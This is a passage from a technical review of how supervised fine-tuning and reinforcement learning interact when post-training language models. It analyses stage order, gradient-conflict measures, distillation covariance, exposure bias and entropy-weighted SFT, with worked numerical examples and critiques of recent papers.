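The fifth premise is harder to accept than the mathematics. Niu and colleagues describe the higher loss as a loss of performance, but a model can get worse at predicting expert text while getting better at the task. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on expert solutions and then with GRPO. Its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 52.2 after SFT to 57.0 after RL. Its average on three tests of science and general knowledge, which neither stage had trained it for, rose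 from 52.4 to 59.9.

The SFT method that gives the best results before RL may not be the best preparation for RL. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this on synthetic logic puzzles by applying RL after each of several SFT variants, which differ in how strongly they train on tokens to which the model assigns low probability. The paper argues that the variant that performs best after SFT does not necessarily perform best after RL.

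### SFT after RL

When SFT follows RL, the question is whether imitation lowers the reward that RL has reached. Niu and colleagues first bound how much SFT can raise it. If SFT moves the model by a KL divergence of at most B, and every reward is at most R in absolute value, the mean reward can rise by at most R√(2B). With R = 1 and B = 0.02, that is 0.2. This bound doesn't imply that SFT lowers the reward.

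The theorem that does imply harm needs stronger premises. RL must have reached a local maximum of the mean reward, and SFT must then move the model away from it while keeping it nearby. Niu and colleagues also assume that, near the maximum, the reward falls by at least a fixed multiple of the KL divergence. If all this holds, SFT lowers the reward. But most of that conclusion is already in the premises, since a small move away from a peak lowers the reward.

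Being at a maximum also doesn't imply the premise about how fast the reward falls, although the proof assumes it does. The mean reward is a weighted average of the rewards of individual responses. If the RL policy still writes responses with different rewards, a small shift towards the better ones raises the average, so the policy wasn't at a maximum. If all its responses earn the same reward, changing their probabilities changes the policy but not the mean reward. A policy that writes responses to which the RL policy gives zero probability is infinitely far away by this measure, so it isn't nearby. The premise therefore can't hold over the set of all possible policies. It could hold within the smaller set that a given network can represent, where a change that helps on one prompt may hurt on another, but Niu and colleagues don't show that it does.

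Another mismatch with practice is that RL with a KL penalty stops short of the highest mean reward. In the earlier example, with the verifier accepting only B and β = 1, RL ends with the model writing B 54% of the time. If SFT then runs to completion, the model's mean reward becomes the expert's, whatever RL had achieved. Copying the original expert would therefore cut the mean reward from 0.54 to 0.2, but copying an expert who writes B nine times in ten would raise it to 0.9.

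The theorem therefore doesn't cover the expert developers would most want to imitate after RL, one who brings better solutions. *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't* (2025) uses such an expert. Its method, ReLIFT, identifies the questions on which the model does worst during RL and collects expert solutions to them. Once it has enough for a batch, it interrupts RL for one step of SFT. When Limozin and colleagues ran ReLIFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model averaged 48.8 on six mathematics benchmarks, while Lv and colleagues got 43.1 on the same six with GRPO alone. The comparison is rough because the runs came from different groups, but it suggests that SFT steps during RL can help.

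### What happened when researchers tried both orders

Niu and colleagues tested their theorems by training Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 600 million parameters, to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. The sentences came from the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), which contains 10,657 examples from the linguistics literature (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018, *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments*). SFT made two passes through the labelled sentences. RL used GRPO, with a reward of +1 for the right label and −1 for the wrong one.

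Running RL after SFT immediately raised the SFT loss on test sentences, eventually above that of the untrained model. In the reverse order, SFT sharply lowered the reward. Accuracy was 69.5% for the untrained model and 67.2% after RL and then SFT. The paper plots the peak that RL reached in between but doesn't state its value.

Both results fit the theorems, but they provide little evidence about what happens when experts and rewards disagree. In this experiment the two agreed, because the expert's answers and the reward both came from the same CoLA labels. Two other things could have caused the interference.

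One is format. The RL reward required a strict answer layout, and the SFT model wrote its labels in slightly different ways. Niu and colleagues allowed for this when they measured accuracy, by searching the whole output for the last "acceptable" or "unacceptable". The SFT loss doesn't allow for such differences, so if RL taught the model a different layout, the loss would rise even if every label were right.

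Imitation and reward training can also conflict over confidence. Suppose the model can tell only that sentences of a certain kind are acceptable 70% of the time. Imitation trains it to match the frequency of the expert's labels by answering "acceptable" 70% of the time. If it does so at random, it is right in 58% of cases (0.7² + 0.3²). RL trains it to always give the likelier answer, "acceptable", which is right in 70% of cases. This conflict comes from the model's uncertainty and can arise even when the expert and the reward agree on every sentence.

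The accuracies themselves are weak evidence. Linguists had marked 70.5% of the sentences in CoLA as acceptable, so a program that always answered "acceptable" would have done about as well as the untrained model. The fall of 2.3 points is also small, because CoLA's two test sets have 530 and 533 sentences, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about two points, or one and a half if Niu and colleagues combined the sets. No model could be expected to get near 100% either. When Warstadt and colleagues asked five doctoral students in linguistics to judge 200 of the sentences, the majority verdict contradicted 13% of the labels. The drop from the RL peak is better evidence than the small fall below the starting point, but it needs a comparison with SFT alone. If two passes of SFT on the untrained model also end near 67%, the second stage overwrote the first, and the result can be explained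 without any special conflict between SFT and RL.

*SRFT* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also compared the two orders, and according to Lv and colleagues they gave significantly different results on the same language model. The expert and the reward probably agreed about the answers here too, because the expert solutions came from DeepSeek-R1 and, as Limozin and colleagues report, the dataset's compilers had removed those that a verifier marked wrong. But a model that learns only part of an expert's method can still lose reward, as in the earlier example of the proof opening, so the order could matter even when every expert solution is correct.

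How much the order of SFT and RL matters, and which order does better, may depend on the SFT settings. Fu and colleagues used an SFT learning rate that was a tenth of the one used in comparable work. When Limozin and colleagues repeated that SFT stage, they got an average of 48.3 on six benchmarks. With the higher rate and a smaller batch, they got 53.8. Jiang and colleagues report in their survey that SFT followed by RL typically gives the highest reported performance when a reliable reward model is available.

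### One objective with two opposing terms

The case against intrinsic conflict starts from an objective that combines the two signals. Lv and colleagues propose

mean reward − μ × KL(p_E ‖ π),

where μ sets the weight of imitation. The KL divergence here runs from the expert to the model, the opposite direction from the usual penalty in RL. It equals the SFT loss minus a constant, so maximising this objective is the same as minimising an RL loss plus μ times an SFT loss. Its gradient is the policy gradient plus μ times the SFT update. Lv and colleagues then write both in a common form, in which a method is a choice of four components: whose text it uses and how it corrects for that, how it estimates the advantage, which updates it blocks for stability, and the gradient of the response's probability, which is the same for all. From this they conclude that the two can train a model jointly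 "without intrinsic conflict".

The algebra is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because any two goals can go into a weighted sum. A reward for long answers plus a reward for short ones is also a single objective with a usable gradient. Suppose the model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the verifier accepts only B. A network gives each answer a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. The table shows how strongly each term in the sum pushes each logit up or down.

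| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward term | −0.15 | +0.21 | −0.06 |
| Imitation term | +0.20 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Sum at μ = 1 | +0.05 | +0.11 | −0.16 |

The imitation and reward terms conflict on A and B and agree on C. Lv and colleagues suggest that, given enough data and suitable assumptions about where it came from, each method in their framework should improve the common objective. In this example, a small SFT step improves that objective only if μ, the weight on imitation, is above 0.75. Below that, the loss in reward outweighs the gain in fit.

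At the best policy for the combined objective, the reward and imitation terms cancel exactly, because otherwise a further step would improve the total. With μ = 1, that policy writes A, B and C with probabilities of about 0.48, 0.45 and 0.07. The reward term there is −0.22, +0.25 and −0.03, and the imitation term is +0.22, −0.25 and +0.03. The terms also end up opposed if the verifier accepts only A. At the start they don't conflict, since both raise A and lower B and C. They begin to conflict when the model writes A more often than the expert does. Training settles with A at 84%, where the imitation term lowers it towards the expert's 70% and the reward term raises it towards 100%.

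The two terms can vanish together only if the model matches the expert and everything the expert writes earns the same reward. The first theorem of Niu and colleagues gives the same condition for zero rise in SFT loss, so the two papers agree about the mathematics. Lv and colleagues show that imitation and reward updates are the same kind of operation with different weights on different text, and that one training run can optimize for a compromise between them. Niu and colleagues show that a model that already matches its expert must match it less closely to gain reward under a KL penalty. Neither result determines whether a given expert's examples will lower a given model's reward, since that depends on the expert, the reward and how far the model's training has progressed.

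The experiments of Lv and colleagues also don't settle whether imitation and reward training must conflict, because their method mostly keeps the two signals apart. Hybrid Post-Training (HPT) has the model attempt each question eight times. For the Qwen models, it applies SFT if all eight attempts fail and RL otherwise. RL would have nothing to learn from when all eight fail, so the two losses never compete over the same question, though they can still interfere through the parameters that all questions share. When Lv and colleagues extended SFT to questions on which one attempt in eight succeeded, the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 41.9 to 38.7. Losing RL on those questions may explain part of the drop, but one would not expect a drop if imitation and reward were interchangeable ways to reach the same goal.

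Both papers recommend that developers treat SFT and RL as one joint problem, Niu and colleagues because the stages interfere and Lv and colleagues because the signals are compatible. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HPT averaged 52.7 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with the 46.5 that Lv and colleagues report for SFT followed by GRPO. But Limozin and colleagues traced weak SFT results in this line of work partly to a fault in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. Under certain memory-saving settings, it silently dropped all but the first of several groups of examples when computing each update. With the fault corrected, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0 on the same six benchmarks. On Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, it averaged 43.7 on a smaller set of tests, compared with 21.5 for HPT.

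## Measuring whether an expert's pull lowers the reward

Researchers can measure during training whether imitating an expert's examples would lower the model's reward. At every step, the angle between the gradients of the SFT loss and the reward shows whether a small imitation update would raise or lower the reward.

### The angle between two updates

A gradient has one entry per parameter. Write g_R for the gradient of the mean reward, and g_E for the direction in which SFT moves the parameters to make the expert's response more likely. A small SFT step adds η × g_E to the parameters, where η is a small positive number. Each parameter's change alters the mean reward by roughly the size of the change times the slope of the reward in that parameter. Adding these effects over all parameters gives

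change in mean reward ≈ η × ⟨g_R, g_E⟩.

The inner product ⟨g_R, g_E⟩ multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and sums the results. An imitation step of size η changes the reward by about η⟨g_R, g_E⟩. The error in this approximation shrinks with the square of η, so if the inner product is negative, a small enough step lowers the reward. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when opposite.

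In the three-answer example, where the verifier accepts only B, we can take the three logits as the parameters. The reward gradient is then (−0.15, 0.21, −0.06) and the SFT direction is (0.20, −0.10, −0.10), as before. Their inner product is −0.045 and their cosine is −0.69. The formula predicts that an SFT step with η = 0.1 will lower the mean reward by 0.0045. When we recompute the probabilities after that step, the mean reward has fallen from 0.3000 to 0.2955.

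When training adds the two losses together, a conflict may only slow the growth of the reward. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CORD*, derive the cost for any two losses. With a weight λ on imitation, a joint step raises the reward at a rate of |g_R|² + λ⟨g_R, g_E⟩, where |g_R| is the length of the reward gradient. RL alone would raise it at a rate of |g_R|², so the share of progress that survives is

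1 + λ × (|g_E| / |g_R|) × cosine.

In the example with λ = 1, the share is 36%. The reward would fall only if λ were above 1.56. Changing λ changes how much progress is lost to the conflict, but not the sign of the cosine. By the same formula, even a slightly negative cosine can greatly reduce progress if the imitation gradient is much longer than the reward gradient.

### What a conflict ratio of one half means

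In *Decouple before Integration*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tracked the conflict between SFT and GRPO while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on both at once. Their "gradient conflict ratio" averaged 0.505 over 100 steps, and its ten-step averages stayed between 0.499 and 0.513. They conclude that the conflict is persistent and makes joint training difficult.

The paper does not define the ratio. It is most likely the share of parameters whose two gradients have opposite signs, a measure the paper uses elsewhere. It can't be the share of steps with a negative inner product, because over ten steps that share would be a multiple of 0.1, and 0.499 is not.

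On that reading, two unrelated gradients would produce a ratio of one half, because the signs of matching SFT and RL entries would differ half the time by chance. Their inner product would also be negative about half the time, but in a model with 7 billion parameters their cosine would typically be only about 0.00001 from zero. To first order, following the SFT gradient would then barely lower the reward, even when the two gradients "conflict". Distinguishing contradictory gradients from unrelated ones therefore requires the size of the cosine.

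If the pairs of gradient entries roughly follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the share with opposite signs is about arccos(cosine)/π. A cosine of −0.69, as in the three-answer example, would then give opposite signs in 74% of parameters, while the measured share of 0.505 corresponds to a cosine of about −0.016. Real gradients often have a few very large entries, which could oppose each other strongly even if the signs overall split evenly, so this conversion can't replace computing the cosine.

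Noise also moves the ratio towards one half, because a training step estimates each gradient from a small batch of responses. Suppose the true cosine is −0.69 but the random error in each estimate is ten times as long as the true gradient. The measured cosine would then be about −0.007, and 50.2% of signs would differ. Comparing two RL gradients from separate batches would give a baseline. If their cosine is also close to zero, a small cosine between the SFT and RL gradients is weak evidence that the two are independent.

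Yuan and colleagues also compared a finished SFT model with a finished RL model, both trained from the same base on the same data. The two kinds of training had moved 44.91% of the parameters in opposite directions, which is slightly less than chance would produce, though the paper calls it severe interference. When they added both sets of changes to the base model, the result averaged 47.8 on six mathematics benchmarks, above both the SFT model (44.1) and the RL model (45.5). If the opposite signs reflected a deep contradiction, adding the changes should have damaged at least one of the two skills.

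Training on both losses at once did much worse, with an average of 40.1. The lengths of the updates might explain this, though the count of opposite signs doesn't. SFT's total change to the parameters was about 30 times as long as RL's. If the gradients in joint training differed by the same factor at λ = 1, a cosine of −0.016 would cancel almost half of RL's progress. A long imitation step can also lower the reward through second-order effects, which the inner product doesn't measure, even when the two gradients are perpendicular.

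The paper's evidence that pruning removes conflicts is weaker than it looks. Yuan and colleagues kept only the largest tenth of RL's changes and counted how many had the opposite sign to SFT's changes. The share fell from 48.33% with all of SFT's changes to 7.1% with only the largest tenth. But a change that pruning sets to zero has no sign, so it cannot count as a conflict. Deleting nine tenths of SFT's changes at random would have lowered the share to about 5%.

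### Conflicts between whole gradients

Yu and colleagues trained a shopping agent with RL and on-policy distillation. The teacher was the same model with written advice added to its prompt. They counted a conflict when the whole RL and distillation gradients had a negative inner product, which happened in 1,322 of 2,741 small batches (48.2%). If each batch were an independent coin toss, the count would usually fall between 1,318 and 1,423, so this result is also compatible with chance.

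A distillation loss can conflict with the reward without reflecting the teacher's judgment of a response. Yu and colleagues tested a correction that removes the part of the distillation gradient that points against the RL gradient. Its largest benefit, a rise in success on household tasks from 65.0% to 80.9%, came with a distillation loss whose gradient doesn't depend on the teacher's probabilities. That loss makes any response the student samples more likely, so the correction cannot have helped there by reconciling the teacher with the reward.

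An average close to zero can also hide two opposite effects. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) measured the cosine between the RL and distillation gradients separately for right and wrong responses, and found averages of −0.11 on right responses and +0.14 on wrong ones. According to the paper, the signs differ because the teacher's correction tends to lower the probability of whatever the student wrote, while RL lowers the probability of wrong responses and raises that of right ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall average would be +0.015, even though distillation helps on wrong responses and hurts on right ones.

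Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, science, logic and code. The parameter changes from different tasks had cosine similarities of about 0.1 or more in absolute value under SFT and about 0.00001 under RL. Training on one task after another lowered scores under SFT and raised them under RL. These results compare tasks trained with the same method, such as mathematics SFT and code SFT, so they don't show whether imitating a mathematics expert opposes the reward for mathematics.

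### How a small step towards the teacher changes the reward

Unlike the cosine, which describes parameters, the covariance result of Xu and colleagues describes next-token probabilities in on-policy distillation. Given the text so far, the student writes token a next with probability π(a), and the teacher does so with probability π_T(a). The log ratio is ℓ(a) = log[π_T(a)/π(a)]. The continuation value Q(a) is the expected reward after token a if the student writes the rest.

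Now move the student's probabilities part of the way towards the teacher's:

π_ε(a) = π(a) × exp(ε × ℓ(a)) / Z(ε),

where Z(ε) makes the probabilities add up to one. At ε = 0 this is the student, and at ε = 1 it is the teacher. Xu and colleagues prove that at the start of the path

- the KL divergence from student to teacher changes at a rate of −Var(ℓ)
- the expected reward changes at a rate of Cov(ℓ, Q).

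Both the variance and the covariance are over the student's own choices of token. The proof takes three steps.

1. The logarithm of π_ε(a) is log π(a) + ε × ℓ(a) − log Z(ε). At ε = 0, log Z grows at a rate equal to the student's average log ratio, m. Each token's probability therefore changes at a rate of π(a) × (ℓ(a) − m).
2. The expected reward is the sum of π_ε(a) × Q(a) over all tokens. It changes at a rate equal to the sum of π(a) × (ℓ(a) − m) × Q(a), which is the covariance of ℓ and Q.
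3. The KL divergence is the sum of π_ε(a) × [log π_ε(a) − log π_T(a)]. At ε = 0 the bracket equals −ℓ(a), so the changing weights contribute the sum of −π(a) × (ℓ(a) − m) × ℓ(a), or −Var(ℓ). The change inside the bracket contributes only the sum of all the changes in probability, which is zero because the total stays at one.

A variance is never negative, so the KL divergence falls whenever the student and teacher differ. The covariance can have either sign, so the reward can rise or fall. A training curve that shows the student approaching its teacher is therefore not evidence that the reward is rising.

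In the three-answer example, each answer is a single token, so its continuation value equals its reward. The student's average log ratio is −0.092 and its average reward is 0.3.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's probability | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Log ratio | 0.34 | −0.41 | −0.69 |
| Log ratio minus its average | 0.43 | −0.31 | −0.60 |
| Reward minus its average | −0.3 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Product of the last two rows, times probability | −0.064 | −0.066 | +0.036 |

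The last row adds up to the covariance, −0.094. The variance of the log ratio is 0.194. As the student starts to move, the KL divergence falls at a rate of 0.194 and the reward at a rate of 0.094. A tenth of the way along the path, the KL divergence has gone from 0.092 to 0.074 and the reward from 0.300 to 0.290.

The example contains both failures that Xu and colleagues describe. The expert's pull moves probability to A, which is worse than the student's average (over-trust), and away from B, which is better than average (over-correction). Lowering C's probability helps, but not enough to make up for these two failures.

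### Why the sign of one correction is not enough

A simpler test checks each token separately. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) counts a conflict when the response is right but the teacher gives the token a lower probability than the student does, or when the response is wrong but the teacher gives the token a higher one. According to the paper, distillation pushes against the verifier's reward in both cases. Xu and colleagues object that such a mismatch doesn't prove the teacher's correction is harmful.

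One reason is that a small step along the path raises a token's probability when its log ratio is above the average, and the average is negative unless the student already matches the teacher. For the expert who writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.71, 0.28 and 0.01, the log ratio of B is −0.07, so the simple test reports a conflict whenever the student writes B. But the average log ratio is −0.44, so B's is above average and a small step raises the reward.

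The other reason is that a response's outcome depends on all of its tokens and on luck. A good step can come before an unrelated arithmetic slip, and the verifier then marks the whole response wrong. In long solutions, most tokens have little effect on the outcome, so the corrections to those tokens will agree with the outcome about half the time.

Measurements by Xu and colleagues fit this explanation. Through most of training, corrections that pointed against the outcome made up about half of the total size of the teacher's corrections. Ordinary distillation in the same setting still raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 3.3% to 42.7%. A student can therefore learn a great deal from a teacher even when about half of the corrections, by size, look wrong by this test.

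### Who finishes the answer

The covariance uses the student's continuation value because the student will have to complete any solution it begins. For example, a problem might be solvable by either a clever substitution or a long check of separate cases. Xu and colleagues give a numerical example of this kind.

| | Substitution | Checking cases |
|---|---|---|
| Student chooses it | 20% | 80% |
| Student succeeds after choosing it | 10% | 80% |
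| Teacher chooses it | 80% | 20% |
| Teacher succeeds after choosing it | 95% | 90% |

The teacher solves the problem 94% of the time and the student 66%. If the student learns to choose routes exactly as the teacher does but gets no better at carrying them out, its success rate falls to 24%. The KL divergence at the choice of route is then zero, so it doesn't reflect this drop.

The result depends on whether the student or the teacher writes the remaining steps. The covariance is −0.31 with the student's success rates but +0.02 with the teacher's, which makes the same correction look helpful. Scoring an expert's step by how often the expert succeeds after it can therefore make a step look helpful when only the expert can follow through on it. In this example, the substitution is the better choice for the student only once the student succeeds with it more than 80% of the time. Distillation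 also trains the later steps, so the student may eventually reach that rate, but its reward can fall before then.

Experiments confirm that a teacher helps far more when it finishes the response itself. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) replaced single tokens in a student's responses with a teacher's and let the student continue. The success rate was 11.31% with the teacher's token, compared with 9.91% when the student chose that token again. The gain was 16.51 percentage points when the teacher wrote 128 tokens and 79.68 points when it wrote to the end. Since a single teacher token helped slightly on average, the two-route example shows a possible case rather than the typical one in this experiment.

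Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, looked for harmful tokens directly. At points where a student could continue in several ways, they had it finish the response many times after each possible token. They used the success rates to calculate the gradient on the logits that would most increase the student's chance of success, then computed its cosine with the distillation gradient. On yes-or-no reading questions, the average cosine was about +0.03 for both students, with a standard deviation of 0.83 to 0.91. The cosine was positive at 50% to 53% of tokens, depending on the teacher.

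The spread of cosines is less dramatic than it sounds, because large cosines are common by chance when there are few directions. If only two tokens are plausible, each gradient raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other, so the cosine is almost always close to +1 or −1. Across billions of parameters, even a cosine of 0.1 would be remarkable.

A better teacher did not produce a much higher cosine. One teacher was the student itself with a correct solution in its prompt, which raised the smaller student's accuracy from 78.5% to 98.5%. The average cosine with this teacher was still only 0.047, meaning that its token-by-token guidance was barely related to what would help the student finish alone.

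### Limits of the covariance result

The covariance describes only the start of the path, and the reward can change direction later, as it does with the expert who writes C 1% of the time. Continuation values also change as the student learns. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) followed a student through 200 updates at points where it could either answer or keep reasoning, measuring its success after each choice by forcing that choice and letting the model finish. The student's success after each choice changed during training, and these changes lowered its expected success in addition to the effect of choosing differently. The covariance cannot predict such changes because it holds the continuation values fixed.

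The result also describes changes in probabilities, but training changes parameters, and this difference can reverse the sign of the change in reward even in the three-answer example. The table gives the initial rate of change in reward for three ways of moving towards an expert. Only the signs can be compared between rows, because the steps have different lengths.

| Way of moving towards the expert | Expert writes 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | Expert writes 0.71, 0.28, 0.01 |
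|---|---|---|
| Path of Xu and colleagues | −0.094 | +0.113 |
| Gradient step on the logits, distillation loss | −0.045 | −0.005 |
| Gradient step on the logits, SFT loss | −0.045 | −0.024 |

For the second expert, the path and the distillation step reduce the same KL divergence, but one raises the reward and the other lowers it. The path changes each logit by its log ratio, so C's probability falls steeply and B gains some of it. The distillation step also multiplies each logit change by the token's current probability. Because C is rare, its probability falls less, and A gains at B's expense. In a real network, tokens and prompts share parameters, which changes the direction again.

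Yu and colleagues point out that limiting the gradient's length does not change the sign of its inner product with the reward gradient. But their optimiser, AdamW, also carries over momentum from earlier steps, rescales each parameter separately and shrinks the weights, so its step can lower the reward even when the inner product is positive.

No one can observe a continuation value directly, but Xu and colleagues show that the verifier's actual 0 or 1 can replace it on average, because both have the same covariance with the log ratio. To estimate that covariance, one can repeatedly let the student choose a token and finish the response, recording the outcome each time. In the three-answer example, about ten samples would usually be enough to show that the covariance is negative. Taking a small SFT step and comparing rewards before and after would require far more samples, about 83,000 responses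 from each model to detect the fall from 0.3000 to 0.2955.

Most tokens in a long solution matter much less than the choice between A, B and C. Armandpour and colleagues generated between 45,000 and 200,000 extra completions per question and included tokens that had at least 20 completions. With 20 completions, a success rate near one half has a standard error of 11 percentage points, but letting the teacher choose one token changed the student's success rate by only about one point or less on average. Many of the individual signs must therefore be due to chance, which also helps explain why they split so evenly. When the researchers gave more weight to positions where the choice of token mattered more, the smaller student's average cosine on wrong responses rose from 0.044 to 0.110.

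## Experts who are right but write differently from the model

In the example with two routes to a solution, a student that copied its teacher's clever substitution solved fewer problems because it could not yet carry the substitution through. Both the teacher's solution and the verifier's scores were correct. A difference in writing style can cause the same problem. If expert text is far from what the model would write, imitating it disrupts habits that already work before it teaches new ones, and the reward can fall even though every expert solution is correct.

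### Accuracy falls before it rises

In *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already had a settled way of answering, on solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell at first, then rose above its starting level, and finally fell slightly. They call these phases shift, readaptation and overfitting. This pattern led them to develop CHORD, which runs SFT and RL together and controls the weight on the expert's text.

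DeepSeek-R1 is much better at mathematics than the model, so the early fall needs explaining. The most visible difference between the two is response length. The table gives averages in tokens, where "best SFT" is the SFT model that scored highest on the tests.

| | Mathematics | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 6,132 | 315 |
| Original model | 659 | 147 |
| One pass of SFT | 9,966 | 259 |
| Best SFT | 8,442 | 527 |
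| One pass of SFT, then RL | 1,322 | 119 |
| Best SFT, then RL | 4,830 | 489 |
| RL alone | 1,423 | 118 |

After one pass through the mathematics examples, the model wrote about 60% more than the expert it was copying. Many of its responses probably reached the generation limit of about 16,000 tokens before finishing. If the finished responses were as long as the expert's, more than a third of all responses must have been cut off this way. In the RL stage, a response that hit the limit without an answer scored −1, while a wrong answer scored 0 or −0.1. The reward therefore penalized a half-learned version of the expert's style, though not the style itself. RL after one pass of SFT reduced the length to 1,322 tokens, about the same as RL alone, so the model kept little of the expert's style.

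In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same dip in nine instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. After SFT on 8,000 long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, the largest model fell from 50% to 45% accuracy on three mathematics tests, and Gemma-3-1B lost about three quarters of its accuracy. The models quickly learned the surface features of careful reasoning. The share of responses in which Qwen models reflected on their work rose from under 5% to about 75%, and in two of these models, responses with reflection were about 2,000 tokens longer than those without.

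Luo and colleagues also tested the models on plain arithmetic with 5 to 15 operations, to separate length from mathematical difficulty. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy fell by 30%, and its answers grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens. In the sample responses they examined, a model trained on the 8,000 examples kept writing "wait" and restating equations but still made similar mistakes.

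The depth of these dips is uncertain. Both groups ran SFT in LLaMA-Factory, which, according to Limozin and colleagues, miscalculates the average loss when responses differ in length. Under some memory-saving settings, it also has the DeepSpeed fault described earlier. Limozin and colleagues list CHORD among the methods whose SFT stage may need checking. SFT that learns too slowly would stay in the dip longer.

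The dip also appears in models that had no settled style before fine-tuning. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained several families of pretrained models on long mathematics solutions. Accuracy in mathematics dipped briefly in some runs. Scores in science, coding and instruction-following often fell further and took longer to recover, but eventually passed their starting level.

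### How exposure bias builds up

Part of the fall comes from exposure bias, a mismatch between the text a model sees in SFT and the text it sees in use. This mismatch develops in stages.

1. During SFT, the model predicts each token from the expert's text up to that point. It never has to continue its own.
2. The SFT loss measures how well the model continues expert text, so it can keep falling while the model's own responses get worse.
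3. In use, the model continues what it has written itself. Sooner or later it writes something the expert would not have written.
4. The examples contain little or nothing that starts from such a point, so the next prediction is less reliable and can take the response further from the expert's text.

This is a particular problem early in SFT, when the model starts writing in the expert's style and continues partly in its own. Neither its earlier training nor the expert's examples prepared it for that mixture. According to Zhang and colleagues, the model later recovers because its own text grows more like the expert's examples, which reduces the mismatch.

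Length makes the problem worse. Suppose each step of a solution has a 1% chance of a mistake that spoils the answer. A 10-step solution is then right 90% of the time and a 100-step solution 37% of the time. The expert can still succeed with 100 steps because it notices and repairs its mistakes. A model that repaired nine in ten of its mistakes would also get 100-step solutions right 90% of the time. The long style works well only when repairs are reliable, and repair is harder to copy than length.

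*How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) derives a similar pattern mathematically. Errors over a long chain of reasoning can vanish, stay bounded, or grow quadratically or exponentially, depending on the amount of training text and the context length. With short contexts, more training text can make long reasoning worse before making it correct.

### A weaker expert in a more familiar style

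If style causes part of the damage, an expert who writes more like the model should cause less damage. Zhang and colleagues tested this on tool use, where a model has to call the right function with the right arguments. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with SFT and then RL. The SFT examples came from either DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a weaker model with a plainer style.

| Training | Score on the tool-use benchmark |
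|---|---|
| RL alone | 77.1 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1, then RL | 76.1 |
| SFT on Qwen2.5-72B, then RL | 77.7 |

The model did slightly worse with the stronger expert than with no expert, and slightly better with the weaker one. The sample responses in the paper show the difference in style. DeepSeek-R1 writes two paragraphs of reasoning before storing a fact about dust storms on Mars. Qwen2.5-72B writes a few sentences about a request for a company report, and gets a detail wrong. It writes that it will use the current date as both start and end, then requests all of April 2023.

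The differences are small, and the scores have no margins of error. The two experts differ in more than style. Short responses also suited the task, since RL alone shortened the 3-billion-parameter model's tool-use responses from 147 tokens to 118. In mathematics, RL alone more than doubled the length of the Qwen model's responses, so a long-winded expert may help more there, but Zhang and colleagues swapped the experts only for tool use.

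### Tokens on which the model is sure and the expert disagrees

Differences in style are spread unevenly over a response. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for them token by token, using entropy to measure the model's uncertainty. Entropy is the sum of −p log p over all possible next tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely. A confident conflict is a token in the expert's text that the model gives low probability when entropy is also low. In their illustration, the model is about to write "ball" and the expert writes "truncated icosahedron". Text sampled from the model contains few such tokens, because when entropy is low the model usually samples a token with high probability.

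Cross-entropy, the SFT loss, gives these tokens large gradients. One SFT step raises the logit of the expert's token in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to that token's own probability. The table compares three situations. In the first two, only two tokens have any probability, and in the third, 20 tokens have 5% each.

| | Agreement | Confident conflict | Uncertainty |
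|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the expert's token | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| SFT loss | 0.05 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Push on the expert's token | +0.05 | +0.95 | +0.95 |
| Push on each other token | −0.05 | −0.95 | −0.05 |
| Entropy | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| Weight under EAFT | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1.00 |

The confident conflict produces a push 19 times as large as agreement does. The table only partly supports Diao and colleagues' further claim that gradients are smaller when the model is uncertain. The push on the expert's token depends only on that token's probability, so it is 0.95 in both of the last two columns. The downward push differs, because it falls entirely on the one token the model strongly favours in a conflict but is shared by 19 tokens under uncertainty. This makes the gradient over all the logits about 1.4 times as long in the conflict.

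To test whether these tokens cause the damage, Diao and colleagues masked those in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, leaving them out of the loss. The model's general abilities then hardly declined, whereas ordinary SFT had reduced them.

Their full method, Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT), keeps every token but multiplies each token's loss by the entropy of the 20 most likely tokens, scaled so that the maximum is 1. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 19,000 correct mathematics solutions from a much larger model. SFT raised the average mathematics score from 68.3 to 69.4 but lowered the average on three general tests from 81.1 to 76.5. EAFT raised the mathematics average to 69.3 and lowered the general average only to 80.1.

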